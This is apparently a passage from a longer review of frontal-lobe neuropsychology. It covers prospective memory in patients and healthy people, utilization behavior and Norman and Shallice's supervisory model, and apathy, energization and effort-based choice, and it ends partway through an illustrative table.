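*The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory*, by Emmanuelle Volle and colleagues, reports how an added intention affected healthy people's speed on another task. They took 816 milliseconds to pick the shorter of two words. When they also had to press the space bar if either word named an animal, they took 974, which is 158 milliseconds slower. But they slowed by almost as much, 139 milliseconds, when they only had to press the bar every 30 seconds and had nothing to look for in the words. In the picture version, they became faster after both instructions. The trials without an intention always came first and there were only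 20 of them, so practice and the choice of items could easily affect the result. People may also delay each response slightly so that they have time to notice a cue. Slowing is therefore only rough evidence that someone is watching for a cue.

### Whether people have to keep watch

According to one view, people carry out an intention only if they give it some attention beforehand, by keeping it active or by checking for the cue to act. *Dual pathways to prospective remembering* (McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment by Rebekah Smith that supports this view. Smith asked people to watch for six words while they decided whether strings of letters were words. Watching for the six words slowed these decisions substantially, and the people who slowed most also did best at responding to the six words.

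This shows that watching for the cue helps, but not that it is necessary. McDaniel and Einstein's multiprocess view is instead that people sometimes watch for the cue and sometimes rely on it to bring the intention back. Someone who decides to press a key on seeing "rake" forms an association between the word and the key. Reading "rake" later may remind them to press it, just as meeting a friend may remind you to give her a message.

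McDaniel and colleagues expect this to work mainly when the ongoing task makes people process the cue as they did when they formed the intention. They call such cues focal. For example, the word "rake" is a focal cue if the task is to recognize words. A cue such as "any word that begins with R" is non-focal in the same task, because people can recognize a word without considering its first letter separately, so they have to watch for the cue.

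The two views make different predictions about people who have stopped watching for the cue. In one experiment, the instructions emphasized the ongoing task, and a single cue appeared after more than 500 decisions about words. By then, response times showed no sign of watching among people with a focal cue and little among those with a non-focal one. People with the focal cue still did well, while those with the non-focal cue did very badly. Success with the non-focal cue depended on whether a person was watching shortly before it appeared.

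In another experiment, people learned that they should press Q if they saw the word "writer", but only during a later image-rating task. The word then appeared unexpectedly during a different task. People responded to it more slowly than to comparable words, although they had no reason to watch for it then.

To check whether the delay came from a vague sense of familiarity, McDaniel and colleagues stopped people at various points in a similar experiment and asked what they were thinking about. None of the 82 participants mentioned the intention before the first cue, but about 40% did just after it.

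These experiments make it hard to maintain that people always have to watch for the moment to act. Response times could miss an occasional quick check, but the thought reports make this explanation less plausible. But cues are not reliable reminders, because most people who had just seen one did not report thinking of the intention. Retrieval also takes some attention. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* describes two experiments by Harrison and colleagues in which people relied on cues while doing a second task. A moderately demanding second task did not disrupt their performance, but having to generate random numbers did.

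The two routes may depend on different parts of the brain. *Structural correlates of prospective memory* (2011) reports that performance on tasks with focal cues is related to the size of the hippocampus, a temporal lobe structure essential for forming lasting memories. It finds no such relationship for non-focal cues. *The Future Orientation of Past Memory* describes an imaging study in which area 10, at the frontal pole, stayed active while people looked for the syllable "tor" but not when their cue was a whole word. If the frontal pole mainly supports watching, patients with damage there should miss non-focal cues and lose track of timed intentions, but still respond to focal cues.

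### Patients who keep the intention and miss the moment

*Knowing Your Lines but Missing Your Cue* (Uretzky and Gilboa, 2010) describes a patient, ZP, who does not fit this prediction. He had damage to the right frontal pole and a lasting problem with prospective memory, but his other cognitive functions, including ordinary memory, were intact. He did very badly at detecting cues during an ongoing task, even cues that healthy people could detect almost without effort.

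ZP still held his intentions in memory even though he missed the cues to act on them. Healthy people usually respond faster to words about an action they still intend to perform than to other words, and this advantage disappears or reverses once they have performed it. ZP showed the normal pattern both before and after acting. However, a memory might be strong enough to speed up a response to a word but too weak to interrupt another task, much as three-year-olds can answer an easy question about a rule they don't follow.

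Carlesimo, di Paola and colleagues (2014), in *Prospective Memory Impairment and Executive Dysfunction in Prefrontal Lobe Damaged Patients*, tested more directly what patients remember. They studied two young men with head injuries, VB and GP, whose damage included area 10. In the event-based test, each man read sets of four words, repeated them forward or backward, and had to press a key if a set contained a target word. Each block had either one target or four. Afterwards, the researchers asked each man what the targets had been.

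In the time-based test, each man had to carry out four small actions, such as switching on a light and turning off a computer, after 15 minutes of paper-and-pencil exercises. He could check the time by turning to a clock on the wall. If he had done nothing two minutes after the time was up, the examiner asked whether he remembered that he was supposed to do something. The test had four such trials, for a total of 16 actions. The table compares each patient with seven or eight healthy people of similar age and education.

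| | VB | Healthy group | GP | Healthy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered targets he had responded to, four-target blocks | 17% | about 70% | 0% | about 80% |
| The same, one-target blocks | 62% | 93% | 50% | 86% |
| Timed trials he started unprompted, of 4 | 1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Actions he got right, prompted or not, of 16 | 13.5 | 14.4 | 15 | 15.3 |

GP didn't start a single timed trial by himself, but after the examiner's question he carried out 15 of the 16 actions correctly. He had formed the intentions and retained them for a quarter of an hour, and he could act on them. His failure was in noticing the moment to act or in retrieving the intention at that moment.

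VB is a more informative case than GP, whose poor scores on several executive tests might explain his trouble. VB scored in the normal range on Raven's Matrices, card sorting, the Stroop test, Trail Making and verbal fluency, and he had completed a degree in philosophy. But he missed so many sessions of a rehabilitation program for prospective memory that the treatment had to stop.

VB's case has weaknesses too. He was injured at seven and was in his twenties when Carlesimo and colleagues tested him, so his brain had developed around the damage, and his mind may never have been organized like other adults'. One of his "normal" scores was also low. On a test of planning a route around a zoo, he scored 3 for accuracy and the healthy group averaged 6.5, but with so few people for comparison the difference was not statistically significant.

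The two men's results also pose a problem for the multiprocess view. McDaniel and colleagues classify as focal a very similar task, in which people repeat sets of five words and tap when they hear one they learned earlier. On this view, the words should have reminded VB and GP to press the key. Perhaps holding four words in mind left them too little attention to be reminded, as generating random numbers did in healthy people. VB's results fit that explanation fairly well, since he was significantly impaired in only one condition when each was analysed separately, and that condition involved repeating the words backward.

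Patients with amnesia fail at an earlier stage. In *Disentangling executive functions and memory processes in event-based prospective remembering*, Kopp and Thöne-Otto (2003) divided 56 patients with brain damage into four groups by whether they had memory deficits, executive deficits, both or neither. Those with executive deficits detected the fewest cues, whether or not they also had memory deficits. Eight patients with severe amnesia retained neither the intention nor its content.

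The results of Kopp and Thöne-Otto show that people must retain an intention to act on it, but that retaining it is not enough. This is not a double dissociation, because one group only missed the moment to act, while the amnesic patients also lost the content of the intention. A double dissociation would require a patient who stops at the right moment and knows that there is something to do, but cannot say what it is. Such a patient may well exist, since most people have had this experience. Kopp and Thöne-Otto sorted patients by test scores and not by the location of the damage, so their study can't show whether frontal damage caused the missed cues.

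### Timed intentions and the right frontal pole

Volle and colleagues looked for the critical regions in 45 patients with localized brain damage and 107 healthy people. Everyone did the event-based task with animals and a time-based task in which they pressed the space bar every 30 seconds while comparing words or pictures. They could press a button to check a stopwatch at any time. Damage to one small region at the tip of the right frontal lobe was linked to poor performance on both versions of the time-based task.

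| Average time between presses | Pictures | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with damage in that region | 48.1 s | 47.8 s |
| Other patients | 32.4 s | 31.7 s |
| Healthy people | 32.9 s | 30.1 s |

The patients with damage there performed much like the other patients on tests of simple attention, inhibition and following several instructions, and they detected animals about as well as the others did.

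A faulty sense of time is a possible explanation, but a counting test doesn't support it. When the researchers asked people to count silently for 100 seconds, at one number every two seconds, patients with damage in the critical region stopped after 65 seconds on average and other patients after 86. Someone who thinks 100 seconds have passed after 65 should press the bar too early, not 18 seconds late. People may sense time differently when they are busy than when they count quietly, but everyone also had the stopwatch. *Subjective Time in Dementia* reports that other studies disagree about whether an accurate sense of time improves prospective memory.

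More probably, these patients didn't think of the intention often enough. They checked the stopwatch about 7 times on average, compared with 15 for other patients and 16 for healthy people. The researchers had counts for only three of these patients, so the difference could be chance. But among both patients and healthy people, those who checked less often tended to press later.

Volle and colleagues cite a study of how healthy people think of a timed intention in daily life. Something incidental prompted 67% of the thoughts, 24% arose for no apparent reason, and only 9% came from deliberate planning. Even a timed intention may therefore depend heavily on chance reminders, and a screen of word pairs provides very few.

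ZP's failure suggests that event-based intentions depend on the rostral prefrontal cortex. The patients in the study with damage to this region performed normally with animals, but there were only eight of them, too few to rule this out. They also had larger lesions than the other patients, and their current IQ averaged 83, compared with 96 or 97 in the other groups, although the groups' estimated IQs before the damage were similar. A wider loss of ability may therefore have contributed to the eight patients' late responses.

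### The gateway hypothesis

Paul Burgess and colleagues proposed that the rostral prefrontal cortex acts as a gateway between two kinds of attention. Its medial part favors attention to the surroundings, and its lateral part favors attention to one's own thoughts. For example, a cook with bread in the oven has to watch the frying pan and also think about the bread. Under this hypothesis, the region matters most when a person has to favor one kind of attention unusually strongly or switch often between the two.

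The hypothesis accounts for a pattern from many earlier imaging studies. Lateral activity is higher and medial activity is lower when people have to remember an intention during an ongoing task than when they do only the task.

In *Rostral Prefrontal Cortex and the Focus of Attention in Prospective Memory*, Benoit, Gilbert and colleagues (2012) tested whether attention explains this pattern. Sixteen healthy people went through the alphabet, judging whether each capital letter contained a curve. Sometimes the screen showed the right letters, and sometimes it showed random ones and people had to continue the alphabet in their heads. In some blocks they also had to respond differently to the three letters of a word such as CUP. A second task, with shapes, had the same structure.

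Part of the medial region was more active when people worked from the screen than when they worked in their heads. It was also more active when they had no extra intention than when they had one. The hypothesis predicts this overlap, but the overlap was incomplete because the effect of having an intention extended higher up the medial surface. Part of the left lateral region was more active when people had an intention.

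Rival accounts explain much of the same activity. *The Future Orientation of Past Memory* emphasizes a "retrieval mode", a state in which people are ready to treat anything they encounter as a possible reminder. That would explain why area 10 stayed active when people had to look for a syllable. This activity doesn't rule out a gateway, since looking for a syllable also requires people to keep thinking about it. Other researchers suggested area 10 coordinates several tasks, prepares for upcoming ones, or combines the results of separate mental operations.

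McDaniel and colleagues argue that most imaging experiments have a more basic problem, because they encourage people to keep watching for cues. In the experiments they list, cues appeared on 3% to 23% of trials. Everyday cues, such as a mailbox for someone with a letter to post, rarely appear every few seconds. The brain activity recorded may therefore come from watching for frequent cues and reveal little about intentions that people put out of mind until something reminds them.

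Patients provide a better test of whether the region is necessary, but their results conflict. Looking for animals while comparing words requires attention to both the screen and a remembered instruction, so if the region is a gateway between the two, damage to it should impair event-based intentions too. ZP's results fit this prediction, but those of the patients studied by Volle and colleagues do not. Uretzky and Gilboa consider their results compatible with the hypothesis, but infer from ZP's intact intentions that prospective memory also has components of its own that survive damage to the region. Almost every task requires some attention to both the world and one's own thoughts, so the hypothesis would be easier to test if it specified how much switching a task must require before damage impairs performance.

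### If-then plans and other reminders

If some patients fail because they don't prompt themselves, linking the intention to an outside event might help. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer developed a technique for making this link, called an implementation intention or if-then plan. Instead of resolving to take a pill every day, a person resolves, "If I sit down to breakfast, then I will take my pill." Sitting down to breakfast should then bring the pill to mind with little effort.

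*The Neural Correlates of Emotion Regulation by Implementation Intentions* describes an experiment by Gilbert and colleagues on why the wording of a plan matters. People had to respond when the same letter appeared on both sides of a screen. Two instructions began with the same "if" clause, but one ended with "I will press the middle button" and the other with "I can score 5 points". People did better when the plan named the action. That wording also went with more activity in the medial part of area 10, while the other went with more activity in the lateral part, which is consistent with the gateway hypothesis.

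This is good evidence that a specific link between cue and action helps healthy people. It is less certain that such a link can compensate for brain damage. In Volle's study, the patients who pressed the space bar late could still respond to animals, so they might well benefit from turning a timed intention into an event-based one. But VB and GP already had instructions that linked particular words to a particular key, and they often missed the words. For patients like them, the cue probably has to be something they can't overlook, such as an alarm.

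An alarm with no message might be enough for VB and GP, because they usually knew what to do once someone prompted them. Manly's tones worked in much the same way. A patient with severe amnesia would not know what the alarm was for and would need a reminder that includes the instruction.

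## Utilization behavior and actions triggered by objects

VB and GP often failed to respond to a cue they had agreed to act on. Some patients with frontal damage have almost the opposite problem, and use objects they see even though nobody has asked them to. The French neurologist François Lhermitte called this utilization behavior in *'Utilization behaviour' and its relation to lesions of the frontal lobes* (1983), which reports five cases. A dinner host with this problem might well see the screwdriver on the counter and start repairing the drawer.

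### Lhermitte's procedure and explanation

*Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014) describes how Lhermitte tested for this behavior. He first moved objects about within the patient's view but far enough from the hands that grasping them took a large gesture. Then, while the patient's hands were free, he showed an everyday object such as a glass and brought it within reach of one hand, without giving any instruction. A healthy person would probably ask what to do with the glass, but these patients took it and used it. They aren't surprised by what they have done, and say that they wanted to do it.

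Lhermitte wrote that, for these patients, the sight or touch of an object "implies the order to grasp and use" it. He thought that the parietal lobes draw people toward the things they see and feel, and that the frontal lobes normally suppress this tendency. Frontal damage would remove that suppression, so patients would depend on their surroundings to prompt their actions. He suspected damage to the orbital surface of the frontal lobes in particular, and perhaps to the head of the caudate nucleus, a deep brain structure closely connected to the frontal lobes.

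*Human autonomy and the frontal lobes. Part II* (1986) describes Lhermitte's observations of two patients, each with damage to one frontal lobe, in more complex situations. He watched them in a doctor's office, a lecture room, a car, a garden, a gift shop, and an apartment. According to Iaccarino and colleagues, describing his home as a museum was enough to make them start studying the furniture and commenting on each picture. A whole setting could prompt an activity, just as a glass had. Lhermitte called this environmental dependency syndrome and regarded it as a loss of personal autonomy that took a different form depending on the patient's character.

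Iaccarino and colleagues mention a similar case from 1992. A former teacher with damage to both frontal lobes entered a lecture room that had a board and pens, and soon began teaching the doctors as if they were his pupils.

These stories come from very few people, and doctors were present throughout. A patient whose neurologist says they are in a museum may play along out of politeness.

### Induced and incidental utilization

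Lhermitte's original procedure has the same weakness. If an examiner silently brings a glass to someone's hand, that person could reasonably conclude that the examiner wants them to use it. Shallice, Burgess and colleagues (1989), in *The origins of utilisation behaviour*, therefore looked for utilization without this implied request. Their patient had damage low on the inner surfaces of both frontal lobes. They gave him other tasks and didn't draw his attention to the objects nearby.

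He picked up and used the irrelevant objects anyway. Shallice and colleagues called this incidental utilization, and kept the term "induced" for utilization that occurs only with Lhermitte's procedure. They graded how organized the behavior was, from toying with an object to carrying out a coherent activity with it.

The patient used objects most often in the brief intervals between tasks. He also used them more often during tasks that involved listening and speaking than during tasks that occupied his eyes and hands. Both patterns fit a model that Shallice had developed with the psychologist Donald Norman, whereas a general loss of restraint doesn't obviously predict either.

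### Norman and Shallice's model

Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, set out to explain how people can do familiar things without thinking about them, and why they sometimes need to pay attention. The model works as follows:

1. Each well-learned action has a schema, a stored routine for carrying it out. Large schemas contain smaller ones, so the schema for driving contains those for steering, braking and overtaking.
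2. Each schema in play has a level of activation. Selecting a large schema activates its parts, and an object or event that matches a schema's trigger conditions activates it further.
3. Schemas that need the same hands or the same mental resources inhibit one another. Norman and Shallice call this competition contention scheduling.
4. A schema takes control when its activation passes a threshold. It then normally runs until it reaches its goal, something blocks it, or the person actively stops it.
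5. A supervisory attentional system can raise or lower the activation of any schema. It can't select one directly, so it controls action only by biasing the competition.

The supervisory system is necessary when a task is new or dangerous, when it requires planning, and when a person has to resist a habit. Otherwise the competition can run without it. Some later neural-network models give active goals an influence similar to the supervisory system's, called top-down bias.

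Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, turned this verbal account into a computer program. Activation runs from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 0.6. On each cycle, the program changes a schema's activation according to

net influence = weighted sum of (top-down + environmental + self + lateral influences) + random noise.

A schema receives top-down influence from larger schemas or the supervisory system, environmental influence from objects, and lateral influence from competing schemas. Self influence helps an active schema stay active.

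A simplified example with invented numbers shows how losing the supervisory system would lead to utilization behavior. A patient is answering questions at a table with a jug and a glass on it, and seeing them raises the activation of his schema for pouring water to 0.7. In a healthy person, the supervisory system lowers this by 0.3, to 0.4, which is below the threshold for action. Without that system, the schema stays at 0.7, above the threshold, and the patient pours. If he is building something with blocks instead, that task needs his hands, so its schema inhibits pouring by 0.2. This leaves pouring at 0.5, below the threshold, and he goes on building.

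That would explain why Shallice's patient used objects between tasks and during conversation. Between tasks, the schema for pouring has no strong competitor. During a conversation it has one, but talking leaves his hands free. The model came nine years before these observations, although Shallice contributed to both.

Lapses in healthy people offer further support. Cooper and Shallice describe a study by James Reason in which 35 people kept diaries of actions that didn't go as planned, and reported an average of just under one each per day. One kind of lapse, the capture error, closely resembles utilization behavior. For example, a person goes into the garage to get the car out and puts on gardening boots instead. People tended to be distracted when they made lapses, with a median rating of 6 on a seven-point scale. If distraction occupies the supervisory system, objects should control behavior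 more, as they do in the patients, though only briefly.

Myrna Schwartz and colleagues found an inconsistency in this explanation. According to the model, familiar activities need no supervision, but slips and utilization behavior both occur during them, so it seems arbitrary to blame a loss of supervision. They suggested that the control of routine actions might itself be weaker, which would explain both behaviors without a separate supervisor.

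The coffee-making errors of Cooper and Shallice's damaged computer program are only indirect evidence about utilization behavior. They damaged the program mainly to reproduce a different disorder, action disorganization syndrome, in which patients make errors within routines. One such patient, HH, put oatmeal in his coffee mug nine times over 28 videotaped breakfasts. Patients with utilization behavior can usually carry out a routine correctly, but they start it without a reason. The program does show that competing schemas can produce orderly behavior and break down in realistic ways.

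### Group studies and the social explanation

Besnard, Allain and colleagues (2010), in *Utilization behavior*, made the first direct comparison between Lhermitte's procedure and Shallice's. They tested 25 people with frontal damage, 10 with damage further back in the brain and 35 healthy controls. They also tried a new method, verbal generation, in which the patient describes how to do an everyday activity and the examiner suddenly uncovers objects that sometimes belong to the activity and sometimes don't. The idea is that talking about an action partly activates it, and seeing the right object activates it further. They found that this method revealed utilization efficiently, and concluded that the content of the task strongly affected whether utilization appeared.

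The same group then tested 60 patients, 30 with frontal damage, 20 with damage below the cortex and 10 with posterior damage. Besnard, Allain and colleagues (2011), in *A contribution to the study of environmental dependency phenomena*, found the behavior to be specific to frontal damage, especially to the right orbital cortex. But its frequency depended heavily on the method. Iaccarino and colleagues give the numbers for the 30 frontal patients:

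| Method | Patients who showed utilization |
|---|---|
| Incidental (Shallice) | 0 |
| Induced (Lhermitte) | 3 |
| Verbal generation | 12 |

Shallice objected that Lhermitte's procedure implicitly invited patients to use the objects, and this objection applies at least as strongly to verbal generation. An examiner who asks how you make coffee and then shows you a coffee pot is strongly hinting that you should use it. The only method designed to avoid such hints found no cases.

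Besnard and colleagues compared frontal patients who depended on the environment with those who didn't. The two groups did equally well on executive tests, except for Stroop completion time. If utilization behavior results from a failure of executive control, the dependent patients should have done worse. Besnard and colleagues therefore proposed a social explanation, in which patients misjudge what the examiner intends and take the object as a request to use it. They also wanted to distinguish a "frontal" syndrome, which includes utilization behavior, from the "dysexecutive" syndrome that Baddeley and Wilson had named.

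The executive scores are weak evidence against Norman and Shallice, because such tests had also failed to identify Baddeley's patients with disturbed behavior in daily life. Still, the social explanation fits the numbers in the table well, since patients used objects only when the examiner seemed to offer them. It fits Shallice's patient less well, because he used objects while the examiner was asking him to do something else. Perhaps induced and incidental utilization have different causes, and most of Besnard's patients had only the induced form.

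In *Executive and social-cognitive determinants of environmental dependency syndrome in behavioural frontotemporal dementia*, Flanagan, Lagarde and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other in 32 patients with the form of frontotemporal dementia that mainly changes personality and behaviour. While the patient was busy with something else, clinicians placed objects such as a pencil or a mobile phone within reach, without comment. They also checked for imitation by clapping, slapping their thighs and giving a military salute. To measure how well patients understood other people's intentions, the researchers used short stories in which someone commits a faux pas.

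Five of the 32 patients used the objects, and neither the executive tests nor the faux pas test predicted which ones. Five cases provide little evidence for or against either explanation. Thirteen patients imitated the gestures, and both kinds of test helped predict imitation. Flanagan and colleagues take this as support for both explanations. However, in their statistical model, sorting more categories correctly and making more perseverative errors moved the imitation score in the same direction. This result is hard to interpret, because perseverative errors are a sign of poor card sorting. Two smaller studies by Besnard's group used other tests of understanding people's intentions and found no relation between performance on them and environmental dependence.

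Utilization was rarer still in a study of patients with degenerative disease. In *The clinical and anatomical heterogeneity of environmental dependency phenomena* (2013), Julien Lagarde and colleagues tested 18 people with the same form of dementia and 21 with progressive supranuclear palsy, which affects movement as well as frontal function. Thirty-four of the 39 showed abnormal grasping or imitation, but only two showed utilization. Grasping was related to scores on every executive test except the Stroop, whereas imitation was not. The behaviors Lhermitte grouped together may therefore not all have the same explanation.

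Other researchers have reported much higher figures. Iaccarino and colleagues cite one study that found utilization in 80% of patients with frontotemporal dementia and in none with Alzheimer's disease, and another that found it in neither group. Flanagan and colleagues point out that the patients in the studies with high figures were more severely ill, and that relatives report utilization more often than clinicians observe it. Even so, a range from 0 to 80% suggests that researchers do not all count the same behaviors as utilization.

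### Damage outside the frontal cortex

Utilization behavior can occur without frontal damage. *"Frontal lobe" utilization behavior associated with paramedian thalamic infarction* (1991) reports a case after a stroke in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the frontal cortex. Paul Eslinger, who had earlier described EVR, and his co-authors suggested that the ability to resist using objects depends on a circuit linking the thalamus and the frontal lobes. In 1995, other researchers described a second case, after a stroke in the right thalamus. In 2002, another group reported utilization behavior after a stroke in the white matter under the upper left frontal lobe, and proposed that broken connections caused it.

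These cases are evidence against linking utilization behavior to just one frontal area. They are compatible with Lhermitte's general idea, because disconnecting the frontal lobes from the rest of the brain could remove their restraint on behavior as effectively as destroying them would. But single cases can't show which connection matters.

Some neurologists now look for the conflict within the frontal lobes instead of between the frontal and parietal lobes. In Gary Goldberg's model, regions on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, including the supplementary motor area, support self-initiated actions, and regions on the outer surface support responses to the environment. Damage to the inner regions would let those responses dominate, and could also leave a patient initiating very few actions of their own.

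### Anarchic hand, imitation and compliance

People with anarchic hand also perform skilled actions that they had no reason to perform, but they object to these actions, whereas people with utilization behavior accept them as their own. In anarchic hand, one hand does something unintended, sometimes undoing what the other has just done, and the patient may say that the arm moves by itself. The two conditions may have related causes. A patient called CU developed utilization behavior after a stroke damaged the supplementary motor area on both sides, and the neurologists who described him thought he might in effect have two anarchic hands. If so, patients may notice that one hand is out of control only when they can still control the other.

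Imitation and utilization often appear in the same lists of symptoms, and Lhermitte regarded utilization as the more advanced stage of a single decline. Flanagan's results don't fit this well. Only three of the five patients who used objects also imitated gestures, and the two scores were almost unrelated (r = .09). Besnard and colleagues also objected that Norman and Shallice's model doesn't explain imitation, because an object may trigger a well-learned action but an imitated gesture needn't be well learned. This objection is weaker for clapping or saluting, which most people have done before.

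Compliance is the hardest alternative to exclude, since a cooperative patient and one who can't resist an object may do exactly the same thing. A simple check is to tell the patient to stop. Lhermitte's rating scale distinguished patients who stop for good, those who stop but start again after a short distraction, and those who never stop. Four of the five patients in Flanagan's study stopped for good, so they may only have misunderstood the situation. The fifth started again even though the examiner's wishes were now clear, which looks more like goal neglect than misunderstanding. Patients who never stop are harder to interpret, because a patient with a grasp reflex may be physically unable to let go.

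### Whether these acts are goal-directed

Iaccarino and colleagues distinguish utilization behavior, which is purposeful, from groping, a repetitive movement toward objects that serves no purpose. In their example, a patient with utilization behavior will take measurements and fetch a hammer to hang a picture. Similarly, a patient who pours water properly adjusts his movements to get it into the glass.

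Versions of the model differ on whether such actions are goal-directed. In Norman and Shallice's original account, goals belonged to the supervisory system, so an action without supervision would have no goal of its own. Schwartz and colleagues argued that even routine actions need goals, and Cooper and Shallice included goals in their program. There, a goal is a condition that may or may not hold, such as the coffee being sweet, and a schema is one way to achieve it. Adding sugar with a spoon and adding sugar cubes can be different schemas for the same goal. By this definition, utilization behavior is goal-directed even when the supervisory system plays no part in it.

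Chris Frith and colleagues have argued nearly the reverse, that these patients can't properly represent their own goals. Normally, people can compare an action with what they want and stop if the two don't match. A patient who has no goal in mind has nothing to compare the action with, so he neither stops it nor finds it strange. This explains the patients' lack of surprise better than Norman and Shallice's model does. But it can't apply to every kind of goal, because someone pouring water needs some idea of a full glass to know when to stop.

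The task's goals may also be present but too weak. Iaccarino and colleagues describe FK, a patient with brain damage from carbon monoxide. The researchers who studied him concluded that he failed to prioritize the task's goals over other information in working memory, and then had trouble suppressing the wrong response. If so, his problem resembles that of the children who knew a new sorting rule only weakly.

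Most of these accounts agree that the patient can still pursue a goal, and that the failure lies in how he acquires it. An object such as the glass prompts the goal, but which goal it prompts depends on the patient's past. The lecture room prompted one man to teach because he had been a teacher, and it would probably have prompted a former cleaner to do something else. The patient's present plans have too little influence on whether he acts on such a goal.

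It is less clear whether the patient keeps the goal once he has it. An examiner could test this by taking the glass away while the patient is pouring. If he looked for another glass, he would have adopted the goal, wherever it came from, but if he turned to the next object in view, the sight of the glass would have been sustaining the action. Flanagan and colleagues recorded whether patients used an object and whether they stopped when told to, which doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

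## Apathy and the loss of self-started action

In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described people who started almost nothing on their own, in contrast to patients with utilization behavior, who start things they have no reason to start. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) reports on three patients who had recovered from toxic encephalopathy, which is brain damage from poisoning. They moved normally or nearly so and their intellect was intact, but they were strikingly inactive unless someone stimulated them. Scans showed damage on both sides of the brain in the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures, mainly in a part called the globus pallidus.

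*Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) describes patients who sit inactive for hours without getting bored. They can carry out plans if someone presses them. They don't show utilization behavior, which is using objects just because they are in view, so objects evidently don't prompt them to act the way another person does.

Laplane's patients could still act but rarely started on their own. VB and GP also did well once an examiner prompted them, but they had been busy with another task when the time came to act, whereas Laplane's patients failed to start even with nothing else to do. It is less clear why prompting helps Laplane's patients. An instruction such as "Go and get dressed" supplies a goal, a moment to begin and a person who expects a result, and the patient may be missing any of these.

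Many patients who have lost self-started action say they have no thoughts when nobody is stimulating them. Laplane and Dubois quote a description of the mind as "a total blank". Not all patients report this. In another group of 13, six had a complete mental blank while awake and one had a partial blank. Other people with brain injuries have plans but don't act on them. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people with adynamia, a lack of drive, who often talk about their goals and know what they want to do, but can't get started. A man who never thinks of cooking dinner and a man who has thought about it all afternoon may both fail to cook, but only the second intended to.

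According to *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, long-term studies have found no significant recovery of self-started action, and some patients get worse.

### Why damage outside the frontal lobes looks frontal

*Frontal Lobe Functions* (Chayer and Freedman, 2001) describes five loops that connect the frontal cortex and the basal ganglia. Each runs from one frontal region through the basal ganglia and the thalamus and back to that region. Damage anywhere along a loop can produce much the same disorder. Chayer and Freedman connect apathy, slowness and trouble staying on a task with the loop that includes the anterior cingulate cortex. The most severe form of this disorder is akinetic mutism, in which a person hardly moves or speaks, and it usually follows damage to the anterior cingulate on both sides.

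Brain scans of Laplane's patients fit this account. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues studied eight people with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides, who had lost their drive but kept their intellect. In the seven whose brain metabolism was scanned, the prefrontal cortex was less active than the rest of the brain. It may have been underactive because it had lost its usual input or because the patients were doing and thinking so little, and we can't tell which from a scan. Lack of oxygen or poisoning had caused the damage, and both can also injure the cortex in ways that a scan of that period would miss.

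### Three forms of apathy

Neurologists use "apathy" for a reduction in goal-directed behavior, whatever the person feels about it. Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois, in *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*, divided it into three forms and proposed a circuit for each:

| Form | What fails | Proposed site of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | Connecting feelings about an outcome with behavior | Orbital and medial prefrontal cortex, and the lower parts of the basal ganglia connected to them |
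| Cognitive | Working out the actions that a goal requires | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and the upper part of the caudate nucleus |
| Auto-activation | Starting thoughts or actions without an outside prompt | Usually the inner part of the globus pallidus, on both sides |

Auto-activation deficit is the most severe form of apathy. The cognitive form overlaps heavily with the planning problems of Goel's patients. It fits the ordinary meaning of apathy poorly, because someone who can't work out how to reach a goal may still want it badly.

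The emotional and auto-activation forms are hard to distinguish in practice. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a retired teacher with lost self-activation who recognized that her nephew's death was tragic. She said it would once have devastated her, but now it was "really not such a big deal". She has signs of both forms in Levy and Dubois's scheme. According to *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy*, however, nobody knows how the three components correspond to the systems that produce normal motivation, and researchers have not studied them extensively in people or animals. The division is useful for describing patients, but the circuits in the table are still hypotheses.

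### Energization

The neuropsychologists Donald Stuss and Michael Alexander used much simpler tasks to study how people start actions. They proposed that one function of the frontal lobes is "energization", which *Understanding Loneliness in Brain Injury* defines as the capacity to start and sustain a voluntary response from within. They linked it to the superior medial frontal region, high on the inner surfaces of the frontal lobes.

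Their main evidence was reaction time. In a simple test, the person presses a key whenever a signal appears, while in a choice test they must first choose between responses. Patients with superior medial damage were slow even on the simple test, which requires no planning and almost no memory. Such patients may take longer over a task without making many mistakes, which suggests that they understand it and can do it. When families see the same problem at home, they often take it for laziness, and clinicians often diagnose it as depression.

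Slow responses can also come from trouble with movement, so they are especially hard to interpret in Parkinson's disease, which slows movement and often causes apathy. *Anterior attentional system efficacy in Parkinson's disease* reports that patients, including those with normal cognition, responded more slowly than healthy people on both simple and choice tests. An earlier pilot, *The Anterior Attentional–Intentional System in Patients with Parkinson's Disease*, found no significant slowing in patients with normal cognition. In that study, patients with mild cognitive impairment had more trouble initiating responses than sustaining them, and a warning signal helped them whether it came one or three seconds ahead. Initiating and sustaining may therefore need separate names, although the term "energization" covers both.

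In *Reversed Procrastination by Focal Disruption of Medial Frontal Cortex*, Jha, Diehl and colleagues (2016) used electrical stimulation to disrupt small areas on the inner surface of the frontal lobes in two people awaiting epilepsy surgery. Disrupting one spot made responses faster. They infer that tissue there normally delays action while alternatives compete, and that a large lesion would hide this effect by also damaging the tissue that produces movement. If they are right, patients with superior medial damage may have lost both a process that starts responses and one that delays them.

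### Reward and effort

A person may also fail to start because the action doesn't seem worth the trouble. Effort-based choice tasks test this by offering a reward for an effort, such as money for squeezing a handgrip, and varying both. A simple model of the choice is

V = aR − kE²,

where V is the discounted value of the offer, R is the reward, and E is the effort as a share of the person's maximum. The weight a measures sensitivity to reward, and k measures sensitivity to effort. Suppose that resting is worth 1, so that a person accepts any offer worth more than that. Here are invented values for three people and two offers:

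| | Small reward, easy (R = 2, E = 0.2) | Large reward, hard (R = 10, E = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy person (a = 1, k = 5) | 1.8, accepts | 6.8, accepts |
| Low sensitivity to reward (a = 0.5, k = 5) | 0.8, refuses | 1.8, accepts |
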